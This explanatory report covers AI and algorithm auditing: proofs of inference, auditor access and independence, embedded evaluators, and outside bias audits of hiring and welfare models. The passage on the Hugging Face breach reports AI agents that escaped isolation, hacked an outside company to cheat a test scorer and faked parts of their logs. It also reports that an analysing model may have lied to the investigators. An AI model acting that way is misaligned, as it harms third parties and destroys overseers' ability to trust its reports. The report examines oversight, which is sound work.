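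FairZK calculates an upper limit on the gap without test data, using the model's weights and summary statistics about the two groups, such as the difference between their averages on each input. Suppose a simple tool adds 2 points for each year of experience and men average 3 years more than women. Experience will then raise men's average score by 6 points more than women's. FairZK extends this reasoning to neural networks, and the limit holds for any applicants who fit the summary statistics. But the limit applies to the model's average output, so it can miss a disparity at the cut-off, as New York's scoring rate can.

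### What the proofs cost

Checking a proof takes between a few milliseconds and a few seconds. Constructing one takes much more computation, because the vendor has to account for every intermediate value in a form of arithmetic that AI chips handle badly.

Proving the fairness of a small model now takes little time. FairZK did it in 343 seconds for a model with 47 million parameters. Zhang and colleagues estimate that an earlier scheme, which proves a model's individual answers, would have needed about four days for a model with 62,000 parameters.

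Proofs take more computation for language models, but the amount needed is falling quickly. The earlier system zkLLM took about 13 minutes to prove the processing of 2,048 tokens (words or parts of words) by a model with 13 billion parameters. Anthropic released FlashProve in November 2026. Its paper *Progress on provable inference for large language models* (2026) presents FlashProve as a way for a provider to commit to a model and prove that each response came from it. *Sable* (2026), a paper on a rival system, reports that Anthropic tested FlashProve on Llama 4 Maverick, which has about 400 billion parameters. Anthropic puts FlashProve's speed at 110 tokens per second on a single H100 chip, according to Razzaq's *Anthropic Releases FlashProve* (2026).

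At that speed, a vendor could prove the model's answers to 1,000 applications of 1,000 tokens each in about two and a half hours. At zkLLM's speed, measured on an older chip with a much smaller model, the same job would take four and a half days. An audit of this size is practical even for a very large model. Proving every score in daily use is much less practical. Song (2026) reports in *FlashProve-Next* that FlashProve's proving time per chip is 71 to 93 times what ordinary software needs to process the same text.

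Song also objects that FlashProve and similar systems prove a version of the model that calculates in whole numbers, whereas commercial services use faster, approximate arithmetic. The two versions can give different answers, particularly on long texts. Song's own system proves a random sample of the calculations the service actually performed. But it would, by default, accept a response even if just under half of the computation was wrong, and lowering that limit to a tenth means the proof takes about 6.6 times as much work to produce.

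Some proofs need less computation but reveal information about the model's weights. *Towards Verifiable AI with Lightweight Cryptographic Proofs of Inference* (2026) describes a method that takes milliseconds, but it checks only one path through the network and reveals the weights along it. The main proof in *Sable* isn't zero-knowledge either. About 20,000 proofs would expose a secret model's weights, so the method suits auditors of models whose weights are already public.

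A vendor can also run the model on a trusted chip that certifies which software it is running. This is fast, but everyone has to trust the chip's manufacturer. For most hiring tools, it is simpler for the auditor to examine a copy of the model on the vendor's premises, record its code from step 1 and rerun a sample of logged applications on it. Zero-knowledge proofs are most useful when the vendor refuses to allow even this inspection, or when applicants want to check a score without relying on the auditor.

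### Trade secrets and applicants' privacy

Companies object to deeper access mainly because it could expose trade secrets and personal data, and both risks are real. A competitor with the weights could copy the product. Goyal and colleagues note that people can extract training data and some of a model's characteristics through queries alone. Logs and training data for a hiring tool contain thousands of CVs.

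While lobbying on the draft AI Act in 2021, Google made the stronger claim that there would always be better ways to verify an AI system than access to source code, such as testing inputs and outputs. Casper and colleagues call this unsubstantiated. The experiments by Goyal and colleagues give the claim some support when an auditor is measuring a gap, but not when the auditor is trying to catch a company that falsifies its answers.

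Neither objection shows that auditors should be refused access, because there are several ways to limit the risk:

- In a secure room, auditors inspect the model at the company's offices and take no copy away. The International Atomic Energy Agency, which employs more than 300 inspectors, similarly examines nuclear facilities on site.
- A restricted interface runs the auditors' analyses on the company's servers and returns only the results. Auditors can develop their tests on a mock model first. The difficulty is that some results would let them reconstruct the weights, so someone has to settle disputes about particular requests.
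- Confidentiality duties make auditors liable for leaks, as in financial auditing. Casper and colleagues argue that a developer's own staff may be a greater risk, since competitors regularly try to recruit them.
- With tiered access, only a few members of the audit team see the most sensitive material. The public gets a redacted report, while the board and sometimes a regulator get the full one.

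Brundage and colleagues add that companies already show confidential material to financial auditors, potential buyers and security testers. They propose four "AI Assurance Levels" so that readers can tell how much an auditor had to rely on the company's word. The lowest level matches the best current practice, and the second requires more non-public information. At the highest level, auditors could rule out significant deception by the company, but the top two levels weren't yet feasible in January 2026.

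A company has good reason to protect applicants' privacy by removing names from the logs and keeping the logs on its premises. But privacy is a weak reason to withhold the logs from an auditor altogether, because the company already holds the records and the audit is meant to protect the applicants.

The same precautions also let the company limit what auditors find. In 2026 AI agents run by OpenAI escaped a test environment and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. According to Goyal and colleagues, three researchers carried out the only outside investigation, working at OpenAI's offices for six days. They could pursue only seven questions agreed in advance and couldn't query the main model involved, and OpenAI could redact any non-public information from their report. Some AI companies now host outside evaluators for longer, which gives them deeper access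 but raises questions about their independence.

Casper and colleagues recommend that auditors disclose what access they had and what methods they used. An audit report on a hiring tool should also list what the auditors asked for and didn't get. If the vendor refused to provide its logs, an impact ratio of 0.95 describes only the applications the vendor chose to supply.

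## What makes an auditor independent

Even an auditor with full access may hold back criticism if the company can punish it for speaking out. An auditor can be free of the company in one respect and depend on it in another, so the usual label of "independent" or "not independent" is less useful than asking who selects and pays the auditor, who sets the scope, who can end the contract, who controls publication, and whether the auditor sells the company anything else.

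### The auditor's ties to the company

If the vendor of the hiring tool can choose who audits it for bias, it may pick a lenient auditor, and auditors who want the work have a reason to be lenient. *Outsider Oversight* (Raji, Xu and colleagues, 2022) cites studies showing that car owners who can choose their inspector prefer lenient ones, and tend not to return to an emissions testing station that gave them a bad result.

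The vendor can also influence the result by choosing what the audit covers, for example by asking the auditor to test for bias by sex but not by disability. Raji and colleagues criticise the pymetrics audit partly because the company helped frame the questions.

METR, a non-profit that evaluates advanced AI models, disclosed in its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* that any participating company could have withdrawn from the assessment partway through for any reason. The companies could also remove non-public information from the report, although METR sent them the draft as a notice, without asking for their approval. A right to withdraw can influence an auditor even if no company uses it, because the auditor knows that an unwelcome early finding could end the work.

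An auditor that sells a client other services has more to lose if the client leaves. Enron paid Arthur Andersen for both auditing and consulting, and many people think Andersen's fear of losing a lucrative client contributed to the accounting that overstated Enron's profits by $1.5 billion. Raji and colleagues also cite a study in which financial auditors did worse work for clients who were willing to buy other services from them later. But a study of expert reports on takeovers found no such effect on quality.

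Independent verification organisations are bodies that states designate to assess AI systems. *Key Institutional Considerations for Designing Effective Independent Verification Organizations* (Kalkar, Chowdhury and colleagues, 2026) proposes banning them from selling advice or repairs to the companies they evaluate. California's 2026 law requires them to demonstrate their independence.

### Familiarity and cooling-off periods

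Auditors can become lenient without any payment. Raji and colleagues cite an analysis of nearly 17,000 supplier audits, which found that inspectors were more lenient with suppliers they had inspected before. Replacing the auditor every few years should help, but a new auditor has to learn the company's systems from scratch, and the evidence on rotation is mixed. One study of financial auditing found few benefits from changing the lead partner, although companies corrected their past accounts more often in the two years after a change.

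A cooling-off period is a minimum gap between working for a company and auditing it, or the reverse. It stops people from reviewing decisions they made as employees and reduces auditors' temptation to please a company they hope to join. US law bars an accounting firm from auditing a company if the company's chief executive or chief financial officer worked on its audit for the firm within the previous year. Brundage and colleagues recommend cooling-off periods in both directions for auditors of frontier AI.

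The AI Evaluator Forum, a group of twelve evaluation organisations, has an independence standard called AEF-1. It bars people from evaluating a company if they or their immediate family directly hold shares in it. In *Manufacturing Independence in AI Evaluation Pt. 2*, Bak-Coleman (2026) objects that the standard's employment check misses recent jobs, past consulting and pending job offers.

Long cooling-off periods would make it harder to find auditors for frontier models because, as Kalkar and colleagues note, the few qualified evaluators overlap heavily with the companies' own staff and contractors. Bias audits would be less affected, because far more people can compare selection rates than can investigate the behaviour of an advanced model.

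### When AI systems do the auditing

Auditors increasingly use AI systems to examine other AI systems, and these may share the same blind spots. Ghanem and Al-Bander (2026), in *Who Audits Whom, on What Substrate, with What Evidence?*, propose grading an audit's independence from 0 to 3 in three respects:

- Control runs from a company reviewing itself (0) to an auditor whom someone else appoints and pays, with enforceable access rights (3). A separate firm that the company pays gets a 2.
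- Shared technology covers the model, its training data, software tools, safety filters and hosting. An auditing system that uses the same model as the audited one gets a 0.
- Evidence runs from the AI system's own account of what it did (0), through logs that its provider controls (1), to records from secure hardware that nobody could have fabricated (3).

The overall grade is the lowest of the three, so a publicly appointed auditor with entirely separate technology would still get only a 1 if it relied on the vendor's ordinary logs.

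The argument about shared technology is mathematical. If the audited system and the auditing system each miss a given fault with probability p, and their misses have correlation ρ, then

probability that both miss it = p² + ρ × p × (1 − p)

If two auditors each miss 20% of faults, both miss 4% when their errors are unrelated, 12% when the correlation is 0.5, and 20% when it is 1, in which case the second auditor adds nothing. Adding more auditors of the same kind helps little, because n auditors whose errors have correlation ρ are equivalent to only n ÷ (1 + (n − 1)ρ) independent ones. At a correlation of 0.5, ten auditors are equivalent to 1.8 independent ones, and the total never exceeds two however many are added.

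The correlation is difficult to know. Ghanem and Al-Bander calculate that a conventional internal audit of an AI agent would reveal only 5.9% of the faults it could in principle detect, but they assumed the main inputs instead of measuring them. The grades are more useful as a checklist than as a measurement.

In an ordinary bias audit, it often doesn't matter whether the auditor and the hiring tool use the same technology, because dividing one selection rate by another doesn't require an AI system. It would matter if the auditor used the same language model as the hiring tool to judge which rejected applicants were qualified. The audit and the tool might both undervalue the same people, and the audit would then report few errors.

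### The experiment in Gujarat

The best evidence on auditor selection and payment comes from pollution control. The Indian state of Gujarat required its more polluting factories to submit a yearly environmental audit, but each factory chose and paid its own auditor. In *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms*, Duflo, Greenstone, Pande and Ryan (2013) describe a two-year experiment at 473 factories. They randomly assigned 233 to a new system and left the rest under the old one.

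The new system made several changes at once. The researchers assigned auditors to factories at random and paid them a fixed fee from a central pool. Technical staff revisited a random sample of the factories and repeated the measurements. In the second year, auditors also earned more for accurate reports.

Under the old system, auditors reported that 7% of factories exceeded the limit for particulates, but 59% exceeded it when the measurements were repeated. Many of the false readings were just below the limit. Under the new system, auditors were 80% less likely to falsely report that a reading met the standard. Auditors who worked under both systems were more truthful under the new one, so the improvement didn't come only from using more honest people.

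Emissions also fell at the factories under the new system, by 0.21 standard deviations relative to the other factories, with the largest reductions at the worst polluters. The effect was modest, but it shows that more truthful audits can change what companies do.

The experiment can't show how much each part of the system contributed, so a government that copied the central payment but left out the re-checks couldn't expect the same results.

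### Whether the result carries over to AI

Auditors in both fields have the same incentive to please a paying client. Raji and colleagues cite similar problems in credit ratings, supply-chain audits and accounting, so AI auditors are probably susceptible too.

However, some AI audits are harder to re-check. In the Gujarat case, a second inspector can measure the same chimney against the same legal limit. A bias audit is fairly similar, because a second auditor can recalculate an impact ratio. But if two experts disagree about whether a model would deceive its developers, there may be no agreed measurement to settle it.

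AI auditors usually work from data that the company supplies. If the company removes unfavorable cases from its logs, even an honest auditor will calculate the wrong ratio. Anyone who rechecks the audit will get the same wrong ratio unless they start from records the company doesn't control.

Random assignment needs a large pool of auditors who can do the same job. Gujarat had such a pool, and one could probably be built for bias audits, but only a few organisations can assess frontier models.

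The fall in emissions is the result least likely to carry over to AI audits. Gujarat's regulator could close a factory or cut off its water and electricity, so polluting factories had reason to fear an honest report. If a hiring audit finds an impact ratio of 0.6 and no regulator intends to act on it, the vendor may leave the tool as it is.

### Who should pay

Most AI companies that commission an audit choose and pay the auditor. This arrangement needs no new law, puts the cost on the company that profits from the system, and gives the auditor access by contract. But companies can shop around for a favorable auditor. Kalkar and colleagues compare this to how banks used credit rating agencies before the 2008 financial crisis. A bank that didn't get the top rating for its securities from one agency could go to another, and investors relied on ratings that understated the risk.

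Kalkar and colleagues prefer a pooled levy, which would work like this:

1. The law requires companies that develop or use AI to pay fees in advance, on a sliding scale.
2. A public or independent body approves auditors, and a separately governed fund administrator collects the money.
3. Auditors bid by submitting a plan, and the administrator chooses among the qualified ones by rotation or competition. The company can object to a documented conflict of interest or lack of qualifications, but can't pick a replacement.
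4. The administrator pays as the auditor completes agreed stages of the work. Auditors earn nothing extra for a favourable result or for finding more failures.

This model is the closest to the Gujarat system. It requires legislation and new institutions, and companies would have a strong incentive to lobby the administrator. Some of the precedents are also weaker than they look. Kalkar and colleagues cite the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board, which collects compulsory fees from American companies, but those fees fund the oversight of auditors, and companies still choose and pay their own auditors.

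Voluntary funds can also leave an overseer dependent on the company it oversees. Meta put $130 million into an irrevocable trust for its Oversight Board, which reviews decisions about users' posts, but the board still relies on Meta to top up the trust. Kalkar and Chowdhury advocate a compulsory fund for evaluations, but they have an interest in one because they work at Humane Intelligence, a company that evaluates AI systems.

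Under public appointment, a regulator chooses the auditor. The company may still pay, as when Britain's Financial Conduct Authority appoints a "skilled person" to review a bank. The regulator can reserve this power for cases where it suspects a problem, which costs much less than auditing every company. Public appointment depends on the regulator having the staff and the political will to use it. The EEOC, for instance, has stopped investigating disparate impact, so it is unlikely to appoint anyone to measure it. Kalkar and colleagues suggest that insulating the body that approves auditors from political shifts and government salary caps may be wise.

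An insurer or a buyer could also pay for the audit. An insurer that covers a vendor against discrimination claims loses money if it underestimates the risk, so it wants an accurate audit. But it cares only about losses it would have to cover, and many rejected applicants never sue. Kalkar and colleagues give insurers a smaller role, as users of audit findings. A large employer also has reason to check a tool before buying it, but it may prefer not to know about bias. Small employers can't afford separate audits of the same product, and each would prefer that another paid. Credit rating agencies sold their ratings to investors until the 1970s, when they began charging the issuers instead.

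Donors pay for much of the outside evaluation of frontier models, so evaluators can avoid taking fees from the companies. But Bak-Coleman (2026), in *Manufacturing Independence in AI Evaluation*, argues that many evaluators share donors and staff with the AI industry and the effective altruism movement. One of his examples is the chief executive of the evaluator Guidelight, who used to advise OpenAI on policy and ethics. Such ties don't mean that any particular finding is wrong, and former employees know where to look for problems. But the ties are a good reason to publish donors' stakes in AI companies, which Bak-Coleman says AEF-1 doesn't require.

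For routine bias audits, the strongest evidence supports funding auditors through a levy, assigning them at random, and re-checking their work. The shortage of auditors for frontier models may matter more than where the money comes from.

### The inquiry into the Hugging Face breach

In July 2026 OpenAI ran its agents on ExploitGym, a set of hacking exercises. About 1,200 agents that OpenAI meant to isolate from each other found a way to exchange messages. About 700 of them then attacked Hugging Face, mainly to learn how the test's automatic scorer worked so that they could cheat.

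OpenAI asked METR and another research group, Redwood Research, to investigate, according to Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026). The three researchers, two from METR and one from Redwood, spread their six days at OpenAI's offices over three visits. Their report, METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), is unusually open about the terms:

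| Question | Answer |
|---|---|
| Who selected the investigators? | OpenAI |
| Who paid? | OpenAI paid no fee, but gave METR free use of its models, worth about $400,000 |
| Who set the scope? | OpenAI and the investigators agreed seven questions, and OpenAI chose the dates to cover |
| Who could end the work? | OpenAI controlled access to its offices and data |
| Who controlled publication? | METR published the report, but OpenAI could remove any non-public information except the general scope and terms |
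| What else did METR have to lose? | Its work relies on strong relationships with AI companies |

The seven questions covered which models took part, what instructions they had, what they did and in what order, how they reasoned, whether they hid their actions, whether they worked together, and whether the exercise itself contributed. OpenAI asked for the last one. The investigators did not examine how well OpenAI's safeguards worked, how far the breach extended, how training had produced the behaviour, or whether OpenAI's own investigation and repairs were adequate. The report therefore provides good evidence about the agents but little evidence about the company.

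OpenAI gave reasons for some of the limits. It said it restricted several details, including the number of direct quotations from the agents' reasoning, to protect its intellectual property. METR's private report had more than 100 quotations, and OpenAI allowed 30 in the public one. OpenAI also said that it had deactivated the main model after the incident, and that neither its own researchers nor the investigators could query it.

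OpenAI also gave the investigators more access than the original agreement required. It had planned one two-day visit, but invited them back twice after they pointed out gaps in the data. They began with about 285 records of agents' activity that OpenAI had selected, and ended with about 1,300. METR says that the additional access greatly strengthened the report, and that OpenAI removed nothing important to the report's conclusions apart from what the report notes.

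An auditor that takes no fee can still feel pressure to keep a company's goodwill. METR writes in a footnote that it knew a report might discourage companies from inviting outsiders in future, and that this affected its judgement calls during drafting, editing and redaction. METR stands by its conclusions, and it deserves credit for disclosing this.

The investigators also relied on OpenAI's technology. They had far too much material to read, so they gave much of the analysis to GPT-5.6 Sol, which ran about 5% of the attacking agents. They found that it often adopted the viewpoint of the agent it was reviewing, and they couldn't rule out that it had lied to them. Under Ghanem and Al-Bander's scheme, the parts of the analysis that no human re-checked would get a very low grade for shared technology. The logs were also imperfect evidence because agents had faked small parts of about 7% of the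 records.

A reader commenting on *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning* on the forum LessWrong blamed OpenAI for demanding restrictive terms and then taking credit for an independent investigation. The reader wanted investigators to have the kind of access and editorial independence that the National Transportation Safety Board, the US agency that investigates plane crashes, has. Such an investigator doesn't need a company's invitation, so it has much less reason to worry about being invited back.

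### Evaluators inside Anthropic and OpenAI

Embedded evaluators work inside a company for weeks or months, with some of the access its employees have. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, proposed the arrangement on September 12, 2026, as a way to verify that companies were slowing the development of more capable models. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, promised to do the same.

Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) announced in October that a METR team had begun receiving "employee-like access". The company argues that it wants to be accountable but can't publish everything, because some information would help malicious actors or is commercially sensitive. Evaluators can see this information and publish their reasoned conclusions. Anthropic says that evaluators shouldn't own shares in the company.

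Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) adds that outsiders used to test mostly the final version of a model, shortly before release. Such tests could not have caught the Hugging Face incident, which arose much earlier in development. The point about timing is sound, although Apollo is itself an evaluator and benefits when developers give evaluators access.

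On November 16, OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* named four evaluators: Apollo, Goodfire, METR and Transluce. The company's protocols cover conflicts of interest, cooling-off periods, disputes and publication. According to Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026), six people from Apollo will spend four months at OpenAI and may publicly explain the conditions and limits of their work. Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* describes a six-week project to review OpenAI's internal tests for deception and similar behaviour.

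Altman had promised "employee level" access, but NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) found the pilot much more restrictive. *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* (Mowshowitz, 2026) welcomes the choice of evaluators and the fact that OpenAI invited them voluntarily, but agrees that the pilot falls short of Altman's pledge.

Other critics object to embedding auditors at all. Maurice Chiodo, a Cambridge mathematician who says he has audited about 30 AI companies, told Krywko in *Can independent AI auditors keep up with frontier AI development?* that evaluators with a badge and a desk will go to Friday drinks and find it hard to criticise people who have become almost friends. Lilian Edwards, an emerita professor of law at Newcastle, called embedding "an absolute recipe for cultural capture". But Chiodo also says that auditors need access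 to people more than to documents, which is hard to get without spending time at the company.

Nuclear regulators have long faced the same problem. The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission stations resident inspectors at power plants and normally moves them within seven years. Bak-Coleman notes that embedded evaluation borrows from this model. But the commission employs its inspectors, so a plant can't choose them or send them away.

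The critics also distrust the companies' control over publication. Amodei's proposal lets Anthropic remove security-sensitive, legally privileged or proprietary information, but not a finding merely because it is unfavourable. Edwards expects commercial and political interests to decide what information qualifies for removal. An outside arbiter for disputed redactions would be a better safeguard than the company's promise, and Kalkar and colleagues' proposal could provide one.

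An arbiter wouldn't remove the pressure on evaluators to please a company so that it invites them back. Bak-Coleman argues that AEF-1 can't stop a company from using future access to influence a current evaluation, and this pressure is strongest when an evaluator has only a six-week or four-month pilot. METR works with both Anthropic and OpenAI, so it has two relationships to protect. Giving evaluators a longer fixed term that the company couldn't cut short, and having someone other than the company choose the next evaluator, would reduce the pressure without reducing access.

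## Audits made without the organisation's consent

Outsiders who audit a system without permission don't rely on the organisation for access, so they can publish whatever they find without fear of losing it. But the organisation doesn't have to cooperate, so they have to get their evidence some other way. They can test the system as a customer would, imitate its users, collect records from real users or, if a public body runs it, use freedom-of-information law.

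### Changing only the name

A paired test, in which two applications differ only in the name, can show whether the name affects the result.

David Rozado audited 22 language models for *Gender and Positional Biases in LLM-Based Hiring Decisions* (2025). Each model received a job description and two CVs, one under a man's name and one under a woman's, and had to pick the better candidate. Rozado then swapped the names and asked again. A model that ignored the names would have picked the woman half the time. Across 30,800 decisions in 70 occupations, the models picked the woman 56.9% of the time.

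The advantage Rozado found for women almost vanished when the models scored one CV at a time. When comparing candidates, most models also tended to prefer whichever came first. An, Huang, Lin and Tai (2025) had five models score about 361,000 CVs with randomly assigned names. The models scored women slightly higher, and Black men slightly lower, than equally qualified white men.

A paired test is good evidence that a name affects a particular model's output under a particular prompt. It's weaker evidence about a commercial hiring tool, which adds its own instructions and cut-offs, and it can't measure the selection rates of real applicants.

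### Gender Shades

Auditors of face analysis usually compare error rates on a labelled test set, because they can't match photographs of different people as exactly as they can match CVs. The best-known example is Gender Shades (2018), by Joy Buolamwini and Timnit Gebru. They collected 1,270 photographs of members of parliament from three African and three European countries, labelled each by sex and skin tone, and submitted them to commercial products that guess a person's sex. The products misclassified at most 0.8% of lighter-skinned men and between 20.8% and 34.7% of darker-skinned women.

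In August 2018 Raji and Buolamwini ran the same photographs through the three products again, and through two that the first audit hadn't covered. The error rates for darker-skinned women were:

| Product | First audit | August 2018 |
|---|---|---|
| Microsoft | 20.8% | 1.5% |
| Face++ | 34.5% | 4.1% |
| IBM | 34.7% | 17.0% |
| Amazon | not tested | 31.4% |
| Kairos | not tested | 22.5% |

All three named companies had released new versions and improved a lot, while two competitors, Amazon and Kairos, still made the kind of errors that the first audit had exposed. This suggests that naming companies leads them to improve. It isn't proof, because nobody had measured Amazon and Kairos earlier, and a company may have improved more on these photographs than on faces in general.

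The audit also seems to have influenced official testing. According to Raji and colleagues, NIST had tested facial recognition for years without measuring demographic differences. When it measured them in 2019, it found that some products were up to 100 times more likely to misidentify Asian and African American people than white men.

### Automated test accounts

Some systems respond to a person's history rather than to a single submission. Auditors test these systems by creating accounts or browser profiles that differ in one respect and using software to operate them.

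Amit Datta, Michael Tschantz and Anupam Datta (2015) tested Google's advertising with 1,000 simulated users. They set the sex of half the users to male in Google's advertising settings and the other half to female. The users all visited job websites, and software then recorded which advertisements Google showed them on a news site. Google showed a coaching service's advertisements for jobs paying over $200,000 to the male users 1,852 times and to the female users 318 times.

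Because the researchers assigned sex at random, they could conclude that it caused the difference, but not determine who was responsible. The advertiser might have asked to reach men, Google's software might have learned that men click more often, or other advertisers might have outbid the coaching service to reach women. Simulated users' browsing is also less varied than real people's, and a company that detects simulated users can block them or treat them differently.

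### Data donated by users

Some audits use real users' records. Reuben Binns and colleagues (2025) studied Uber's pay using records of 1.5 million trips by 258 British drivers, who had obtained their data from the company under data protection law and shared it. After Uber introduced dynamic pricing, its median share of the fare rose from 25% to 29%, and differences in pay between drivers grew. Uber disputed the figures.

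Simulated accounts could not have shown what drivers earned. But people who volunteer their records may be unusually dissatisfied or well organised, and 258 drivers are a tiny part of Uber's workforce. For a bias audit, the donors would also have to state their race or sex. Researchers also cannot tell from the records why two donors received different offers.

### The Rotterdam welfare model

Auditors can use freedom-of-information law to get documents, data and sometimes the model itself, but it normally covers only public bodies, and these can refuse requests. Lighthouse Reports, an investigative newsroom, has used such laws to examine how European governments choose which welfare recipients to investigate. Its *Unprecedented experiment on welfare surveillance algorithm reveals discrimination* (2023) describes more than 100 requests in a dozen countries. Of the dozens of cities the reporters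 contacted, only Rotterdam shared its code.

Between 2017 and 2021, Rotterdam used a model with 315 inputs to rank its 30,000 welfare recipients, and investigated about 1,000 of the highest-scoring each year. The inputs included age, sex, language skills and caseworkers' comments on people's appearance. The city eventually gave Lighthouse Reports the model file as well as the code, but refused to release the training data on privacy grounds and sent charts summarising it instead. The reporters found the individual records, without names, in the file containing the charts. Rotterdam said this should not have happened and asked them to delete the records. The reporters kept the records for the analysis, citing the public interest, and said they would delete them after publication.

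With the model and the records, the reporters could run a paired test on a whole population. They made two copies of the data, changed everyone in one copy to a man and everyone in the other to a woman, and scored both. The model was 1.25 times as likely to flag the women. In the same test for language skills, it was 2.2 times as likely to flag people with poor Dutch as people with good Dutch. A "migrant mother" profile was over five times as likely to exceed the threshold as a single Dutch man.

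The reporters never learned which people had broken the rules, so they couldn't calculate error rates. Some of their altered records may also combine traits that rarely occur together, such as being 60 and having a toddler.

Rotterdam accepted the overall findings, said it had reached similar conclusions in its own tests, and agreed that language skills were an unacceptable proxy for migrant background. It had changed the inputs four times before suspending the model in 2021.

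### Swedish parental benefits

In Sweden, Lighthouse and the newspaper Svenska Dagbladet got the outcomes but not the model. The Social Insurance Agency, which scores parents who claim benefits for staying home with a sick child, refused their requests for three years. When they asked for figures that the agency had already printed in its annual reports, it called those confidential too.

They got around this by asking the agency's supervisor, ISF, which had examined the model in 2018 and released the data behind its report. The data covered 6,129 investigations from 2017. The model had chosen 5,082 of the people, and the agency had chosen the other 1,047 at random, which shows how often each group makes mistakes when nobody is targeting it. Lighthouse Reports found these ratios:

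| Comparison | Chance of selection | Chance of a false alarm | Share of flags that were right |
|---|---|---|---|
| Women to men | over 1.5 | over 1.7 | 0.93 |
| Foreign to Swedish background | nearly 2.5 | 2.4 | 1.20 |
| No degree to degree | 3.3 | over 3 | 1.19 |
| Below to above median income | 3.0 | over 3 | 1.09 |

The evidence of bias is strongest for women. In the random sample they made no more mistakes than men, yet the model selected them more often and was right about them less often. For people with a foreign background, the measures conflict as they did for COMPAS. The model wrongly flagged them more often, but its flags were also more often right, so the agency could defend it as accurate.

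The figures have two major limitations: they are from 2017, and ISF supplied a separate table for each characteristic with no way to link them. This protects individuals, but nobody can use the tables to check how the model treated women with a foreign background.

The agency did not dispute the analysis, but replied that a false alarm is no disadvantage because a human investigator makes the final decision, and that its models are more accurate than random selection. Yet it had designed its own two-step fairness test. A group fails the first step only if its share among the people the model selects is double or half its share in the random sample, or differs by more than 30 percentage points. Men made up 44% of the random sample, so a model could pass while selecting about three and a half women for every man. Only groups that fail go on to the second step, which checks whether the flags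 were right.

Sweden's data protection authority, IMY, opened an inquiry in June 2025. Its letter to the welfare agency, *Tillsyn enligt dataskyddsförordningen*, cites the Lighthouse investigation. The agency stopped using the model that summer. IMY's *Beslut efter tillsyn enligt dataskyddsförordningen* (2025) records that IMY then closed the case without deciding whether the model had been lawful. Computer Weekly's *Swedish welfare authority suspends ‘discriminatory’ AI model* reports that the agency said it had withdrawn the model to assess whether it complied with the EU's AI Act, and that it now gets absence data from employers. The outside audit probably helped end the use of the model, but it didn't lead to a ruling that would bind future systems.

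### Amsterdam's attempt at a fair model

Amsterdam agreed to its audit, which shows what a cooperative agency can add. The city was building a model to decide which welfare applications to investigate, and it wanted to treat groups equally. It gave Lighthouse Reports the code and documents immediately. Data protection law prevented it from sharing individual records, so the reporters designed tests, and the city ran them and gave the reporters only the totals.

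The first model flagged 53% of non-Dutch applicants and 35% of Dutch ones. Among people who did not need investigating, it wrongly flagged 44% of the non-Dutch and 26% of the Dutch. To correct this, the city gave some past cases more weight than others in training, and the gap on its chosen measure, the share of each group wrongly flagged, nearly disappeared.

Amsterdam used the corrected model on real applications from June to August 2023, and the bias reversed. The model was now more likely to wrongly flag Dutch applicants than non-Dutch ones, and 22% more likely to wrongly flag women than men. It also led to more investigations without being noticeably better at finding applications that deserved one, and the city dropped it that November.

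This model would have passed a single audit before launch. The reporters could identify the reversal from the totals, but they couldn't explain it. They also had to trust the city's calculations. They saw no sign of tampering, but the city couldn't fully reproduce its earlier results when it reran parts of its analysis.

### The British fairness analysis

Britain's Department for Work and Pensions (DWP) uses a model to check requests for advances on Universal Credit, the main working-age benefit. The Public Law Project, a legal charity, obtained the department's February 2024 fairness analysis through a freedom-of-information request. The analysis showed statistically significant disparities by age, disability, marital status and nationality. But the department had blacked out the details, so readers couldn't tell which age groups fared worse, or whether the model flagged disabled people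 more or less often than others, according to Computer Weekly's *DWP ‘fairness analysis’ reveals bias in AI fraud detection system*. Officials said publishing the details would help people game the system.

Parliament's Public Accounts Committee, drawing partly on the charity's evidence, criticised the department for not doing enough to understand the effects of machine learning. The department promised to publish its bias analysis, as Public Law Project's *DWP needs to assess bias in its automated systems says committee* reports. In July 2025 it released figures for the previous financial year in DWP's *Universal Credit Advances Model* (2025). A referral sends the request to an official, and "upheld" means that the official refused the advance:

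| Comparison | Chance of referral | Share of referrals upheld |
|---|---|---|
| Aged 16–24 to 35–44 | 1.67 | 1.21 |
| Aged 55–65 to 35–44 | 2.80 | 0.58 |
| Non-UK to UK nationals | 2.27 | 0.97 |
| Reported an illness to did not | 0.37 | 0.55 |
| Couples to single claimants | 0.83 | 0.24 |

The model referred older people much more often, and was wrong about them more often too. Whether it treated non-UK nationals fairly depends on the measure. Officials upheld about the same share of referrals for UK and non-UK nationals, so by that measure the model was even-handed. But it sent non-UK nationals to a review that ended in approval more than twice as often as it did UK nationals.

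Of the characteristics protected by British equality law, the department measured only age. Too few of the people referred had answered its voluntary questions on the others, so the figures do not cover race or sex.

The department concluded that there was minimal concern about discrimination, but said it would retrain the model to reduce the disparities by age and nationality. It argued that a referral delays a legitimate payment by a median of one day, that the model is about three times as effective as random checks at finding fraud, and that an official always makes the decision. Officials aren't told whether a case came from the model, which reduces the risk that they defer to it. These are better answers than the Swedish agency gave, but the median doesn't show how long the worst-affected claimants waited.

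The department's openness has since been uneven. The IMA, which protects the rights of EU citizens in Britain, looked into the disparity by nationality and closed the matter in August 2026. IMA's *DWP’s fraud investigations, risk reviews and suspensions of Universal Credit* (2026) says that classified information satisfied the IMA that nationality is not a factor in the model. That doesn't explain the disparity, because a model can select by nationality through proxies. In October an MP asked how many claims AI had referred for investigation, and what the rates were by protected characteristic. UK Parliament's *Social Security Benefits* (2026) records the department's reply, which said that it doesn't use AI to refer claims directly for fraud investigation and gave no rates. A month later, IBTimes UK's *DWP Tests AI To Select Universal Credit Reviews* (2026) reported that the department was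 testing another model, this time to choose existing claims for review.

### Whether the figures help fraudsters

The Swedish and British agencies both defended secrecy as a way to stop fraudsters from evading detection. This is a reasonable argument for withholding a model's code or exact inputs, but a much weaker one for withholding figures on how often it selects each group. A woman who learns that the Swedish model selects women more often can't use that knowledge to avoid being selected, and the agency declined to explain how such figures would help anyone escape investigation.

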